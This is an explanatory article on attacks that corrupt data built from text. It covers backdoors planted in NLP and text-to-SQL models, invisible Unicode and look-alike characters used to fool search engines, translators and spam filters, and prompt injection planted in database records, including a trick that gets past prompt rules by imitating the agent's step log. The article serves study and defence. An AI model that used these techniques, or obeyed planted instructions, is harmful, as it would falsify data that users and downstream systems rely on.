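# How attacks on language-processing systems corrupt the data that other systems rely on

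## How text becomes data, and how the data goes wrong

Language-processing systems are programs that read human language and turn it into data that other software can use. A search engine turns web pages into an index. A translation service turns a Turkish sentence into an English one, an email filter gives each message a label, and extraction software turns scientific papers into a database of facts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text and can do all of these jobs. Any program, model or person that uses the result is a downstream system. Downstream systems usually accept the result without checking it, so an attacker who can falsify the data doesn't need to break into them.

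### One sentence, from characters to a database

An invented company might publish this notice: "Tarn Foods recalls oat bars sold in May." A computer stores it as a row of numbers, one for each letter, space and full stop. Software processes only the numbers, so it can treat two texts that look identical on a screen as different. A tokeniser then cuts the row into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "recalls" may become "recall" and "s". The model uses the tokens to compute probabilities, such as one for each label it could give the notice, or one for each word that could come next in a Spanish translation.

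The surrounding software picks a likely result and saves it. After a second or so, it has produced a label ("product recall"), a translation, a search index entry that lists the page under "recall", and an extracted fact with three parts (Tarn Foods, recalls, oat bars). The fact goes into a knowledge graph, which is a database of entities and the relations between them. A supermarket's stock program might query the graph every night and block recalled products at the till without ever opening the notice. If the graph contains "oat cakes" instead of "oat bars", the tills block oat cakes and keep selling the recalled bars.

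### What integrity means

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *data integrity* in its security glossary as the property that nobody has altered data without authorisation in storage, in processing or in transit. A separate entry, *DI*, also covers destruction and loss, including by accident.

Both wordings leave open whether the data has to be true. A 2007 standard for industrial control systems, reproduced on IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* page, limits the term to the constancy of values and leaves out the trustworthiness of their source. The *Data Integrity* page of IEEE, the engineers' association, includes the correctness of stored values. The narrow reading is not much use for data made from text. Suppose someone publishes a forged recall notice. A crawler copies it exactly, the database stores it without error, and its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint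 that changes when the file changes) matches at every check. The record is false even though its values never changed. Data integrity therefore has to mean that data is accurate, complete and changed only in authorised ways.

Security engineers consider integrity alongside confidentiality (who can read data) and availability (whether authorised users can access it when they need it). An employee who leaks the recall notice a day early breaches confidentiality, and a database crash on the day of the recall reduces availability, but the notice is still correct in both cases.

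*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (AI 100-2), divides attacks along the same lines. It uses "privacy" for confidentiality and, for generative systems, adds misuse, which means getting around a developer's limits on a model's output. However, it defines integrity as a property of the AI system rather than of the data. An integrity violation forces the system to work against its intended purpose and produce output that suits the attacker. Repairing the system does not necessarily correct the data it has already produced. For example, after an engineer repairs a manipulated email filter, three months of wrongly labelled mail may remain in the archive.

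Integrity failures in text-derived data take five main forms. The recall notice can illustrate each of them.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| A false record added | The graph gains a recall of a rival's biscuits that never happened |
| A true record altered | "May" becomes "March", and shops pull the wrong batch |
| A record lost or hidden | The notice drops out of the index, and a search for recalls misses it |
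| A wrong label or rank | The classifier files the notice under "advertising", or the search engine puts it on the ninth page |
| A result that is wrong only when a trigger appears | The classifier handles recall notices properly unless they contain one harmless-looking phrase, and then marks them "routine" |

The forms partly overlap. A record ranked low enough is in effect hidden, because few people reach a ninth page of results. A trigger can set off any of the other errors, but it has its own row because a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never see the fault.

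### Chosen errors and general decay

In targeted corruption, an attacker falsifies chosen items and leaves the rest working normally. General degradation lowers the quality of the data or the system as a whole, and can result from an attack or from a process with no attacker behind it.

Poisoning that degrades a whole model is much easier to defend against than targeted poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that the first usually shows up in the model's standard performance scores, but they call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". Much of the difficulty is that a targeted attack can change very little of the data. One false record among a million lowers a database's accuracy by 0.0001 percentage points, which no routine quality check would register, but a pharmacist who looks up that record will still get false information.

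The NIST taxonomy classifies general degradation as an availability problem, on the grounds that nobody can use a bad enough model. This classification suits the data less well than the model, since people often keep using a mediocre system for months and storing its output.

### Where attackers get in

An attacker can corrupt the data through the examples a model learns from, the text it processes, or the stored material it looks up while answering.

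Poisoning means adding or altering data so that a system that learns from it, or looks things up in it, produces wrong results. The classic target is training data, and developers collect much of their training text from the open web, where outsiders can write. Poisoning can plant a backdoor in a model, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023) recounts a simple case in which the trigger was "screenplay", a word so ordinary that it would hardly make a human reader suspicious. Researchers inserted it into negative film reviews, labelled the reviews positive and added them to the training set of a sentiment classifier. The trained model rated a scathing review negative with 91% confidence, but when "screenplay" was added to the same sentence, it rated the review positive with 95% confidence.

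Attackers can also tamper with the model itself and then distribute it to others. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, note that researchers use "poisoning" for both methods, though the risks differ because the victim still runs the training in data poisoning, while the attacker runs it in model poisoning. Marulli, Verde and Campanile (2021), in *Exploring Data and Model Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning-Based NLP Systems*, tested a variant on software that identifies names of people, places and organisations, a step in building many knowledge graphs. They altered the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. In this preliminary study, the software made errors while appearing to work as usual.

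An attack on the input changes the text a model receives without changing the model. *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) sorts these changes by size, from characters to words to whole sentences. Adding a space that turns "cat" into "c at" may be enough to cause a wrong prediction.

Prompt injection, by contrast, is text that a language model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this can happen because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A developer's request to summarise a page and the page itself arrive as one run of tokens, and nothing in that format reliably marks where the instructions end. If the recall notice contained a sentence telling any summarising program to leave out the product's name, a model might follow it and save a summary without the name. The user may type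 the injected text, or a third party may plant it in material that the system will read later. Planted text often harms the user. Researchers have used prompt injection to produce false summaries and to suppress sources.

Attackers can also target the stored documents that a system consults when it answers a query. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model fetches documents from a collection and bases its answer on them. Companies like this method because they can update the model's source material without retraining it. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can change that material in the same way. The document may contain a prompt injection, but a false statement is enough if the system fetches it and the model repeats it, and the model may then be working exactly as its developer intended.

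Researchers often report two numbers in experiments on these attacks. The poisoning rate is the share of a dataset that the attacker controls. It means little without a unit, because the attacker's share of the documents can differ enormously from their share of the sentence pairs or tokens. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system gives the result the attacker wanted. If a backdoored classifier mislabels 90 out of 100 messages that contain the trigger, the rate is 90%. Fendley and colleagues pair this rate with the model's clean performance, which is how well it does on untouched data. An attack that scores high on both is worrying because the owner sees a model that seems to work normally.

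### The spam filter of 2008

An early experiment shows most of these ideas in a system simple enough to follow by hand. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free email filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attack aimed to make the filter throw away legitimate mail, whereas spammers usually try to get junk past a filter.

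SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of past spam that contains the word and *b* is the share of past legitimate mail that contains it. A word found only in spam scores 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0. The filter pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores into one number for the message. By default, it marks the message as legitimate if that number is 0.15 or less, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" otherwise.

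For the attack to work, the owner must periodically retrain the filter on incoming mail, and the attacker must be able to send some of that mail. The attacker's messages enter the training set correctly labeled as spam, but they are full of words that also appear in legitimate mail.

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "tender" occurs in ten of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. Then 101 attack emails arrive, each containing "tender". The share *a* rises to 101 in 5,101, about 2%, while *b* stays at 0.2%, and the score jumps to 0.91. If the attack emails instead contained a common word that occurs in 400 legitimate and 20 spam messages, its score would rise only from 0.05 to 0.23. The attack therefore distorts the scores of less common words most, such as names and trade terms.

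Nelson and colleagues built two attacks on this principle. An attacker who knows only the victim's language can use the dictionary attack to make the filter less accurate overall. Each attack email contains a whole word list. One version used a spelling dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and did more harm because it included slang and common misspellings. Adding 101 of the Usenet emails to an original 10,000, about 1% of the total, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most people would switch it off.

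As the researchers point out, the 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the text, because it counts messages and the attack emails were very long. When the Usenet emails made up 2% of the messages, they held about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail together, or roughly 86% of all tokens.

The focused attack is meant to stop the victim from reading a particular message the attacker expects, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends emails containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the rival firm, its products and its staff. The experiment used an inbox of 5,000 messages and 20 randomly chosen target messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, 300 attack emails (6% of the inbox, though the paper prints 16%) changed the classification of 60% of the targets. With half the words guessed and 100 attack emails, the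 filter misclassified 32% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Twenty messages is a small sample, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The researchers then tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message, compares the errors on a set of known mail, and rejects messages that increase the errors too much. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary email and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not detect the focused emails, because they affected the filtering of a message that had not yet arrived, and testing on known mail did not reveal this. A second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to fit the shifted scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder during a dictionary attack, but the filter labelled nearly all the spam "unsure".

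Both attacks violate availability in the paper's terms, because legitimate mail fails to get through. To the recipient, they look like integrity failures, because a message is labeled wrongly and then hidden.

SpamBayes is an older kind of filter that scores each word independently and ignores sentence structure. Even in 2008, some products used such a learner as only one part of a larger filter, and the percentages can't be applied to a modern language model. Attackers did later try the tactic on bigger targets. Vassilev and colleagues record several large-scale efforts around 2016 to poison Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails.

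### Why the errors spread

A wrong answer on a screen can do its harm just once, but a stored one can do harm each time a program reads it. Suppose the forged recall notice stays online for two days before its host removes it. Deleting the page does not delete the false fact that software has already extracted from it, so the fact remains in the knowledge graph and the supermarket's program still reads it on the third night.

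By then the error has probably been copied. Another company imports the graph, a translation service translates the entry into Spanish, and a crawler collects the translation for someone's training set. Flaws in models spread in a similar way, because developers build many applications on a small number of large models, and a flaw in one model can reach every application built on it. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both further training by later users and additional safety training.

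The copies also tend to lose the evidence of forgery. A careful reader of the original web page might have noticed the odd address or the clumsy logo, but the extracted fact records only a company, a verb and a product. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes the same effect in preparing training data, where routine steps such as normalising text and removing duplicates can strip out irregularities that might have revealed tampering. People who use the result may never see the manipulation behind it. Worse, two databases that both took the forged recall from the same page appear to confirm each other.

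The remedy for this problem is provenance, a record of where data came from and what has been done to it. Provenance lets the owner of the graph find and remove every fact that came from the forged page, and warn anyone who imported a copy. Without it, an owner who knows that something in the database is false has to check the records one by one. The US National Security Agency (2025) and its partner agencies treat the data supply chain as a risk area separate from deliberate poisoning and from the gradual drift of data away from the conditions a model learned from.

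## Invisible characters in searched, translated and filtered text

An attacker can corrupt data made from text by changing a few characters in a way that readers won't notice, without touching a training set or a stored collection. Nearly all modern text uses Unicode, a standard that gives every character a number, called its code point. The Latin "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic "а" used in Russian is number 1072, though most fonts draw them the same way.

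### Four ways to alter a word

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) sorts the possible changes into four kinds. The table applies each to the word "recall". Tokenisers differ, so the last column gives only one plausible outcome.

| Change | What a reader sees | What the computer stores | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | recall | r, e, c, a, l, l | "recall" |
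| Invisible character | recall | r, e, zero-width space, c, a, l, l | "re", unknown, "call" |
| Look-alike letter | recall | r, e, c, Cyrillic а, l, l | unknown |
| Reordering control | recall | right-to-left override, l, l, a, c, e, r | unknown, "ll", "acer" |
| Deletion control | recall | r, e, x, backspace, c, a, l, l | "rex", unknown, "call" |

These characters have legitimate uses. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models read altered program code, explains that the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps apart two letters that a font would otherwise join. Reordering controls such as U+202E help display text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts, such as an English phrase in an Arabic newspaper. Backspace and delete codes come from an older character set. They are the least practical of the four for an attacker, because most browsers show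 traces of them and copying usually loses the deleted letter.

Fraudsters used such tricks long before anyone tested them on language models. Boucher and colleagues trace look-alike characters to July 2000, when a fake site spelled PayPal's address with a capital "I" for the final "l" and collected passwords. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) reports that in late 2018 the security firm Avanan found phishing emails that got past Microsoft's Office 365 filters by using zero-width characters in their links. Research on models started with visible look-alikes. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reported that they sharply reduced the performance of the best models of the time but had little or no effect on human readers.

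### Wrong labels and wrong translations

Pajola and Conti tested a simple attack on 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They inserted zero-width spaces into the negative words of 1,094 hateful messages, either one in the middle of each word or one between each pair of adjacent letters. The attack affected 11 of the 12 services, eight of them strongly. The table gives the median results for two kinds of service, as a negativity score and a translation score that each run from 0 to 1. The translation score measures how closely the Italian translation of the altered message matched that of the original.

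| Company | Negativity: original, one space, all gaps | Translation match: one space, all gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 | 1.0, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.63, 0.40 |
| IBM | 0.92, 0.56, 0.13 | 1.0, 0.58 |
| Microsoft | 0.95, 0.24, 0.05 | 0.47, 0.34 |

Google Translate turned one altered death threat into the Italian for "I love you". The attackers had not aimed for that translation and could not choose the result. The alterations had less effect on the two abuse detectors in the test, lowering the median toxicity score from 0.95 to 0.83 for Google's and from 0.99 to 0.86 for Microsoft's.

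These differences probably arise because the services handle unknown characters differently. To check this, Pajola and Conti trained six small sentiment classifiers. A model that read whole words and dropped unfamiliar ones labelled 38% of altered negative messages positive, up from 7%, because it had dropped the insult. Another model read single letters and was immune because discarding unknown characters restored the original message.

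*Bad Characters* covered all four kinds of change and used a more careful attack. Boucher and colleagues tested eight systems from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, a site that distributes models. The systems were used for translation, abuse detection, name recognition, emotion recognition, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another. An attack program tried many placements of up to five changes, kept the most damaging ones and varied them over several rounds. It needed no knowledge of the model and only had to submit text and read the output. The researchers found that one change could significantly lower a vulnerable system's performance, and that three were enough to break most of them.

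In one example, an English sentence appeared on screen as a request to send money to account 1234. The digits were stored as 4321, with an invisible control character that reversed their display order, and the French translation gave the account as 4321. Anyone who compared the two versions on a screen would blame the translator, and a payment system that took the number from the French text would pay the wrong account. The translation model itself is intact, unlike one trained on planted mistranslations, and it translates the clean sentence correctly.

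In another example, five deletions cut an insult's toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%. A platform that trusted the score would label the message harmless. The false label could mislead a researcher who counts abuse in the platform's archive, or a developer who uses the archived messages to train the next filter.

The attacker could often also choose which error the system made. With five changes, the attack made the model that detects contradictions give a chosen label in up to 80% of attempts, compared with about 33% for unaltered text (because one of the three possible labels was already right). For name recognition the figure was 90.2%, but an attempt counted as a success if even one token in the sentence got the chosen label. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the systems, probably because their tokenisers ignored them.

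A single "change" in these results can add more than one character to the stored text. Each reordering added ten and each deletion added two. The tests used only 20 sentences for each commercial translator, compared with 500 for the open model, because every query cost money. Still, the sentences crafted against Google's translator also worked against Microsoft's, and vice versa.

### Pages that a search cannot find

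Search engines match words by their character codes, so an altered page can drop out of ordinary results while anyone who has its address can still read it. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues tested this in *Boosting Big Brother* (2023) with copies of Simple English Wikipedia. They put 100 articles online in one normal and seven altered versions, asked Google and Bing to index them, and searched for the normal titles. They also indexed altered copies of the whole encyclopedia in Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine.

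Google missed every indexed page with zero-width spaces, look-alike letters or reordered text. It found nearly all the pages with zero-width joiners or non-joiners, which suggests that its engineers had already dealt with those two characters. Bing missed nearly all the pages with look-alikes or any of the three invisible characters, and Elasticsearch missed nearly all the pages in all seven altered versions. But the researchers had altered every character of the text, which is more than most attackers would need. *Bad Characters* gives the example of a company disguising the bad news in its financial filings so that analysts' search tools miss it.

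The reverse attack steers a particular group of people towards false pages. A seller of a useless drug builds several websites that praise it, replacing one letter of the drug's name with the same rare look-alike on all of them. The seller then advertises the drug on social media under the altered name. People who copy that name into a search engine see the seller's pages at the top, because hardly any other page contains that exact string, while people who type the name get normal results. *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, points out that regulators would probably never see the false pages. By contrast, an investigator can find false documents that are planted for everyone to find.

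Altered queries also got poor results on the open web. Boucher and colleagues took 100 ordinary questions and made between one and nine changes at random places. Three reordering changes left only about a tenth of Google's usual results, and nine zero-width spaces left about a third. The chatbots of the time relied on the same kind of search. When a question contained look-alike characters or reordered text, Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard cited almost entirely different sources than they did for the unaltered question.

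Plagiarism checkers and automatic fact-checkers have the same weakness. Grammarly's plagiarism checker recognised none of the 50 altered quotations in the 2023 study. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used these changes to hide evidence from automatic fact-checkers. Its attack program tended to alter the names and main verbs that a claim depended on, which also made the document harder for the fact-checker to retrieve.

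### Text recognition that adds the characters itself

In all of these cases the odd characters arrive with the text, so a filter on incoming text could catch them. In *Invisible Threats*, Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) built an attack in which the incoming document contains no such characters. They planted a backdoor in optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns a picture of a page into text. When a patch of a few pixels appeared on or beside the letter "a", the software wrote the "a" correctly but added an invisible character after it.

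An employee who compares the scan with the extracted text finds no mistake. The text then goes to a translator or a classifier, where the extra character can cause the damage that *Fall of Giants* measured. Conti's team relied on those earlier results and did not run the translation or classification steps.

Researchers trained 60 models on images of Shakespeare sentences in more than 100 fonts, poisoning between 0% and 100% of the training images. They report a success rate of about 90% at the higher poisoning rates, but this figure averages the share of triggers that produced the invisible character with the accuracy of the visible text. A clean model scores close to 50% because it reads the text well and reacts to no triggers. Since text accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a score of 90% means that at least 80% of the triggers worked.

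Conti and colleagues assume that the attacker may supply the model and so control all of its training, which would make it possible to poison most of the training set. Even heavy poisoning lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, because the visible text in the poisoned examples stays correct. Someone who downloads the model and tries it on ordinary scans would have little reason to suspect it.

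### Tests from 2026

The Google and Microsoft results above apply to the services as they were from 2021 to 2023. The researchers had warned the companies before publication, and the same tests might give different results now. Two studies from 2026, one of spam filters and one of chatbots, provide more current evidence.

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether altered characters survive transmission to a phone, which earlier work had mostly not examined. They sent ten messages of each type from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and to an iPhone, over both ordinary SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor. Invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact and displayed properly on both phones. Reordering failed because the sending app corrupted the control character while composing the message. A laboratory test of reordering is therefore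 little guide to the risk from text messages, though the trick may still work in documents and on web pages.

The researchers then sent spam to three filtering apps with their default settings. They used a new SIM card with no history, so the apps had to classify messages by their text rather than by a blacklist of senders. The table shows the share of spam each app caught.

| App | Unaltered | Visible space in a keyword | Invisible characters | Look-alikes |
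|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

All three apps let more than half of the disguised spam into the inbox. A plain space in the middle of a word was nearly as effective, but a recipient may notice the broken word, while a message with invisible characters looks normal. Open models downloaded from Hugging Face varied widely. Invisible characters cut one model's detection rate from 99.7% to 17.6%, but another's only from 94.1% to 90.6%. Salman and colleagues told the developers of the apps and services about the results six months before publication and got no reply.

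Chatbots cope much better with altered text. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to write homework questions that students could read and chatbots could not. Simply swapping in look-alike characters ("homoglyphs") mostly failed. ChatGPT and Gemini still solved a well-known textbook problem after the researchers altered nearly every character, which made it hard even for people to read.

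The researchers then searched for look-alike characters that the chatbots did not recognise, and found one for the digit 7. They used it in a question about the product of 7*x* and *y*. ChatGPT left out the 7 without comment and proved the statement for *xy*. The statement is true in both cases, but the chatbot had solved a different problem from the one on the page. Alexander and colleagues think it fell back on the familiar textbook version. They say the method also worked on Gemini and Claude.

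When a model extracts data from text, it can reconstruct a damaged word from its context but usually can't reconstruct a damaged number. If a recall notice contains "reca11", any good model will understand it. But if one digit of the batch number is replaced with an unfamiliar look-alike, the rest of the sentence doesn't show what the digit should be, and the model may store a plausible but wrong number.

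### Cleaning the text

The obvious defence is to clean text before a model or an index uses it. Unicode normalisation converts different codes for the same character into one standard form. For example, "é" can be a single code point or an "e" followed by an accent. A broad version called NFKC also turns full-width and mathematical bold letters into plain ones. It doesn't change the Cyrillic "а", which Unicode treats as a separate letter, and it keeps zero-width spaces, reordering controls and backspaces. Normalisation alone will therefore miss most of the attacks described here.

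The Unicode Consortium publishes two tables of look-alikes, one of characters that fonts should draw identically and one of characters that people commonly confuse. Software can use them to replace each look-alike with its usual counterpart, but doing this everywhere would ruin real Russian or Greek text. A narrower rule converts or flags only words that mix alphabets. It would catch "recall" spelled with one Cyrillic letter but miss a word made up entirely of look-alikes, such as the Russian "сор" (litter), which looks exactly like the English "cop".

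Invisible characters are easier to remove. When Pajola and Conti stripped them from the altered messages, the scores of VADER, a widely used free sentiment program, returned to their original level. Stripping them is safe for most English text, but Persian needs the zero-width non-joiner for correct spelling. In *mi-khāham* ("I want") it separates the prefix from the verb without a space, and deleting it joins letters that should stay apart. A filter that strips it from every page would damage a Persian search index even with no attacker involved. Several Indian scripts and many combined emoji also depend on invisible joiners. A better filter would decide by context, keeping the non-joiner between Persian letters and removing it between Latin ones.

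Software can handle reordering and deletion controls as the screen does, by putting the letters in their displayed order and carrying out the deletions. Boucher's teams also suggest a warning when such characters turn up, for example a highlight in the search box.

A more general defence is to draw the text as an image and read it back with OCR, so that the model receives only what a person would see. Boucher and colleagues tried this on the attacks against Facebook's translation model. It stopped all the invisible characters, reorderings and deletions, and most of the look-alikes. But OCR makes mistakes, and the translation quality of normal text fell by 6.2%. It also takes extra computing for every sentence, and the OCR software has to be trustworthy, because a backdoored model of the kind Conti's team built could put invisible characters back into the cleaned text.

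Developers can also train a model on altered examples. Salman and colleagues tried this on their own spam filter, which initially caught 99% of normal spam but only 41.3% of spam with look-alike characters. Training on every kind of alteration raised the second figure to 99.5%. Training only on inserted letters and invisible characters raised it to 79.7%, so the protection carried over only partly to an alteration missing from the training data.

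They also combined seven downloaded filters and treated a message as spam if any one of them flagged it. This caught 83.4% of the look-alike spam, while a majority vote caught 24.7%. It also produces more false alarms, which matter a great deal when spam is rare. If 5% of messages were spam, one in every seven flags would be a false alarm even with their well-trained single filter, which wrongly flags only 0.82% of legitimate messages.

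After an engineer adds a cleaning step to a search engine, the altered pages stay hidden until the engine indexes them again. The engine has to clean pages and queries by the same rules, or a cleaned query will still fail to match an uncleaned page. Keeping the original text with the cleaned copy also helps, because it preserves evidence of tampering and provides a backup if the filter damages text in a language its designers did not consider.

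## Questions that make a database assistant change the data

Altered characters corrupt text before software turns it into data. An attacker can also use a database assistant to corrupt stored data or the answers people get from it. The assistant translates each question from ordinary language into a database command and runs it, often without anyone checking the command first.

### From a question to a command

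Most business databases store tables and take commands in a language called SQL. A text-to-SQL system writes these commands for people who don't know the language. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for connecting language models to other software. The toolkit puts the user's question and the names of the tables and columns into a prepared prompt, and the model writes a query. The toolkit then runs the query and adds the result to the prompt, and the model answers in plain language.

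Suppose a small wholesaler has a table of five orders.

| Order | Customer | Status | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | paid | €120 |
| 2 | Birch | paid | €80 |
| 3 | Alder | cancelled | €300 |
| 4 | Cedar | paid | €50 |
| 5 | Birch | refunded | €150 |

The manager asks what the paid orders come to. The model should write this query:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE status = 'paid'`

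The database adds up the amounts in the rows that meet the condition after WHERE, and the assistant reports €250. SELECT only reads the table, whereas UPDATE alters rows, DELETE removes them, and DROP removes the whole table. A model can write these commands just as easily, and the database will run them if the assistant's account has permission.

The weakness resembles SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A vulnerable website inserts whatever a visitor types, such as a surname, between two quotation marks in a ready-made SQL command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by SQL can end the surname early, and the database runs the rest as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance and sending the visitor's text separately, as a value that cannot alter the command.

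A text-to-SQL system doesn't use a fixed command. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) explains that the model helps build the query, so an attacker can make it produce harmful SQL with a request in plain words. Developers can still pass names and dates from a question as parameters, but the model also chooses the tables, the conditions and the type of command, and it has to base those choices on the user's request.

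### Tests on commercial applications

In 2022 and 2023, researchers tested six commercial applications: Baidu's question-answering service Baidu-UNIT, ChatGPT, and four smaller products named AI2sql, Text2SQL, AIHelperBot and ToolSKE. All six produced harmful commands. Often the researchers only had to put a piece of SQL in the question where a name belonged, and the model copied it into the query.

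Every product except Baidu's wrote SQL without running it, so the researchers ran the commands on their own database server. Some commands revealed details of the database, such as the account name. Others deleted the server's administrative database or kept the server busy with pointless calculations.

Baidu-UNIT did run its queries, and it had better protection. Its database was read-only, and the service seemed to strip suspicious symbols from questions. However, it did not clean the text in tables that clients uploaded, so the researchers put their SQL in a table cell. They worked out the name of the database account by testing one guess at a time and checking whether a question returned any rows. Another command made one of the servers unusable. The read-only setting made tampering harder, but it did not prevent the leak or the crash.

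The researchers reported the flaws to all the companies, and most fixed them. Baidu and AI2sql cooperated with the tests and paid rewards.

The same team planted backdoors in four open models, two versions each of BART and T5, by adding 420 poisoned examples to a standard training set of 7,000 questions with matching queries. The triggers were three sentences from a spell in a Harry Potter novel. When the team tried them on 20 databases that were not in the training set, the models produced the planted command in all 60 attempts. Accuracy on normal questions fell by at most one percentage point and sometimes rose. But users are unlikely to type one of these triggers by accident, and a reviewer who saw one in the training data would find it suspicious.

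### A backdoor from about 31 examples

In *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used fewer examples and much less conspicuous triggers. They assume that an attacker using their method, ToxicSQL, fine-tunes a text-to-SQL model on partly poisoned data and uploads it to a site such as Hugging Face, where developers download it for their own products. The triggers included the command "Sudo" at the start of a question, and a colon or a double question mark at the end. Each poisoned example pairs a question containing a trigger with one of four kinds of harmful query.

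| Addition to the query | Effect | Does read-only access stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A comment mark before the condition | The database ignores the condition and uses every row | No |
| A condition that is always true | The database uses every row | No |
| An instruction to wait | The query ties up the database | No |
| A second command that drops the table | The data is gone | Yes |

The researchers poisoned T5-Small, T5-Base and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and later several Llama models. They counted an attack as successful only if the query contained the harmful part and ran. In their best-known result, poisoned examples made up 0.44% of the question-query pairs, or about 31 for a training set of 7,000, and T5-Base produced the comment attack in 79.41% of attempts. The attack still succeeded 61% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.24% (about 17 examples), but failed completely at 0.11% (about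 eight).

Most of the experiments used higher poisoning rates, 4.47% or 10% depending on the kind of query. At these rates, attacks on T5-Base succeeded 52% to 86% of the time. The comment attack worked best and the always-true condition worst. Qwen, tested on these two attacks, produced them in 69% to 86% of attempts.

The backdoor had a mixed effect on normal accuracy. The clean T5-Base model got the right result for 61.5% of ordinary questions. Under the comment attack, this fell to 56.3% with 0.44% poisoning, but only to 60.9% with 4.47% poisoning. Oddly, less poison did more damage, which may be due to chance variation between training runs. A developer could notice a five-point loss, but only by comparing the model with a clean copy.

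Other checks did little better. ONION, a program that looks for words that make a sentence less fluent, flagged 26% of questions with a double question mark, none of those with a colon, and 8% of untouched questions. Two SQL checkers, SQLFluff and SQLLint, let every harmful query through, but they mostly look for errors and untidy formatting, so this was an easy test for the attack to pass. Further training on clean data also failed to remove the backdoor. The attack's success rate fell from 80% to 78% in one case and rose from 75% to 77% in another.

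The double question mark is a worrying trigger because ordinary users can set it off without the attacker being present. An impatient employee may type "How much did we sell??" and get a false figure, then ask again with one question mark and get the right one. Most people would assume the chatbot was unreliable.

### Typed attacks and planted ones

An attacker can also misuse an assistant whose model is sound. Pedro and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. In a direct attack, the user types a request that leads the model to write a harmful command. Developers often add a prompt rule forbidding changes to the data, but the researchers got around such rules. For example, they imitated the format in which the toolkit records its earlier steps, so that the forbidden command looked like something the assistant had already done.

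In an indirect attack, the attacker plants an instruction in a record that the assistant will later read. In the researchers' example, anyone can post a vacancy on a job board, and one posting contains an instruction to tell every user that there are no jobs. When another user asks for the latest vacancies, the model writes a correct query and the database returns the right rows. But the model follows the instruction in one of them and tells the user, who never sees the posting, that there are no jobs.

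The team tested five open-source applications that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Some relied on LangChain or LlamaIndex and others on their own code. Some applications had no way to write to the database or ran only one query per question, so not every attack was possible in every application.

| Attack | Combinations of application and model in which it worked |
|---|---|
| A typed request changes the data | 8 of 8 |
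| A planted instruction falsifies the answer | 9 of 9 |
| A planted instruction makes the assistant run another command, which changes the data | 5 of 6 |

Attacks on GPT-4 generally needed more careful wording than attacks on GPT-3.5, but they could still succeed. The results agree with the team's first paper on the subject, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), which found LangChain applications highly susceptible to these attacks. The attacks can also be partly automated. The team trained a small model on 361 malicious prompts from the manual tests, and it reproduced almost half of the successful attacks.

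According to Pedro and colleagues, publicly documented cases of attackers destroying a customer's database this way are still rare, perhaps because victims seldom disclose them. Public vulnerability registers do list the underlying flaws. The most recent entry Pedro and colleagues cite is CVE-2025-67509, and they note that some recorded cases involve tools that were supposed to be read-only.

### A wrong total from an intact table

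Much of this research looks at deleted tables and leaked records, which somebody will probably notice. A false answer is harder to spot. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant runs on a backdoored model, and the manager's question happens to contain the trigger. The model adds an always-true condition to the query:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE status = 'paid' OR 1 = 1`

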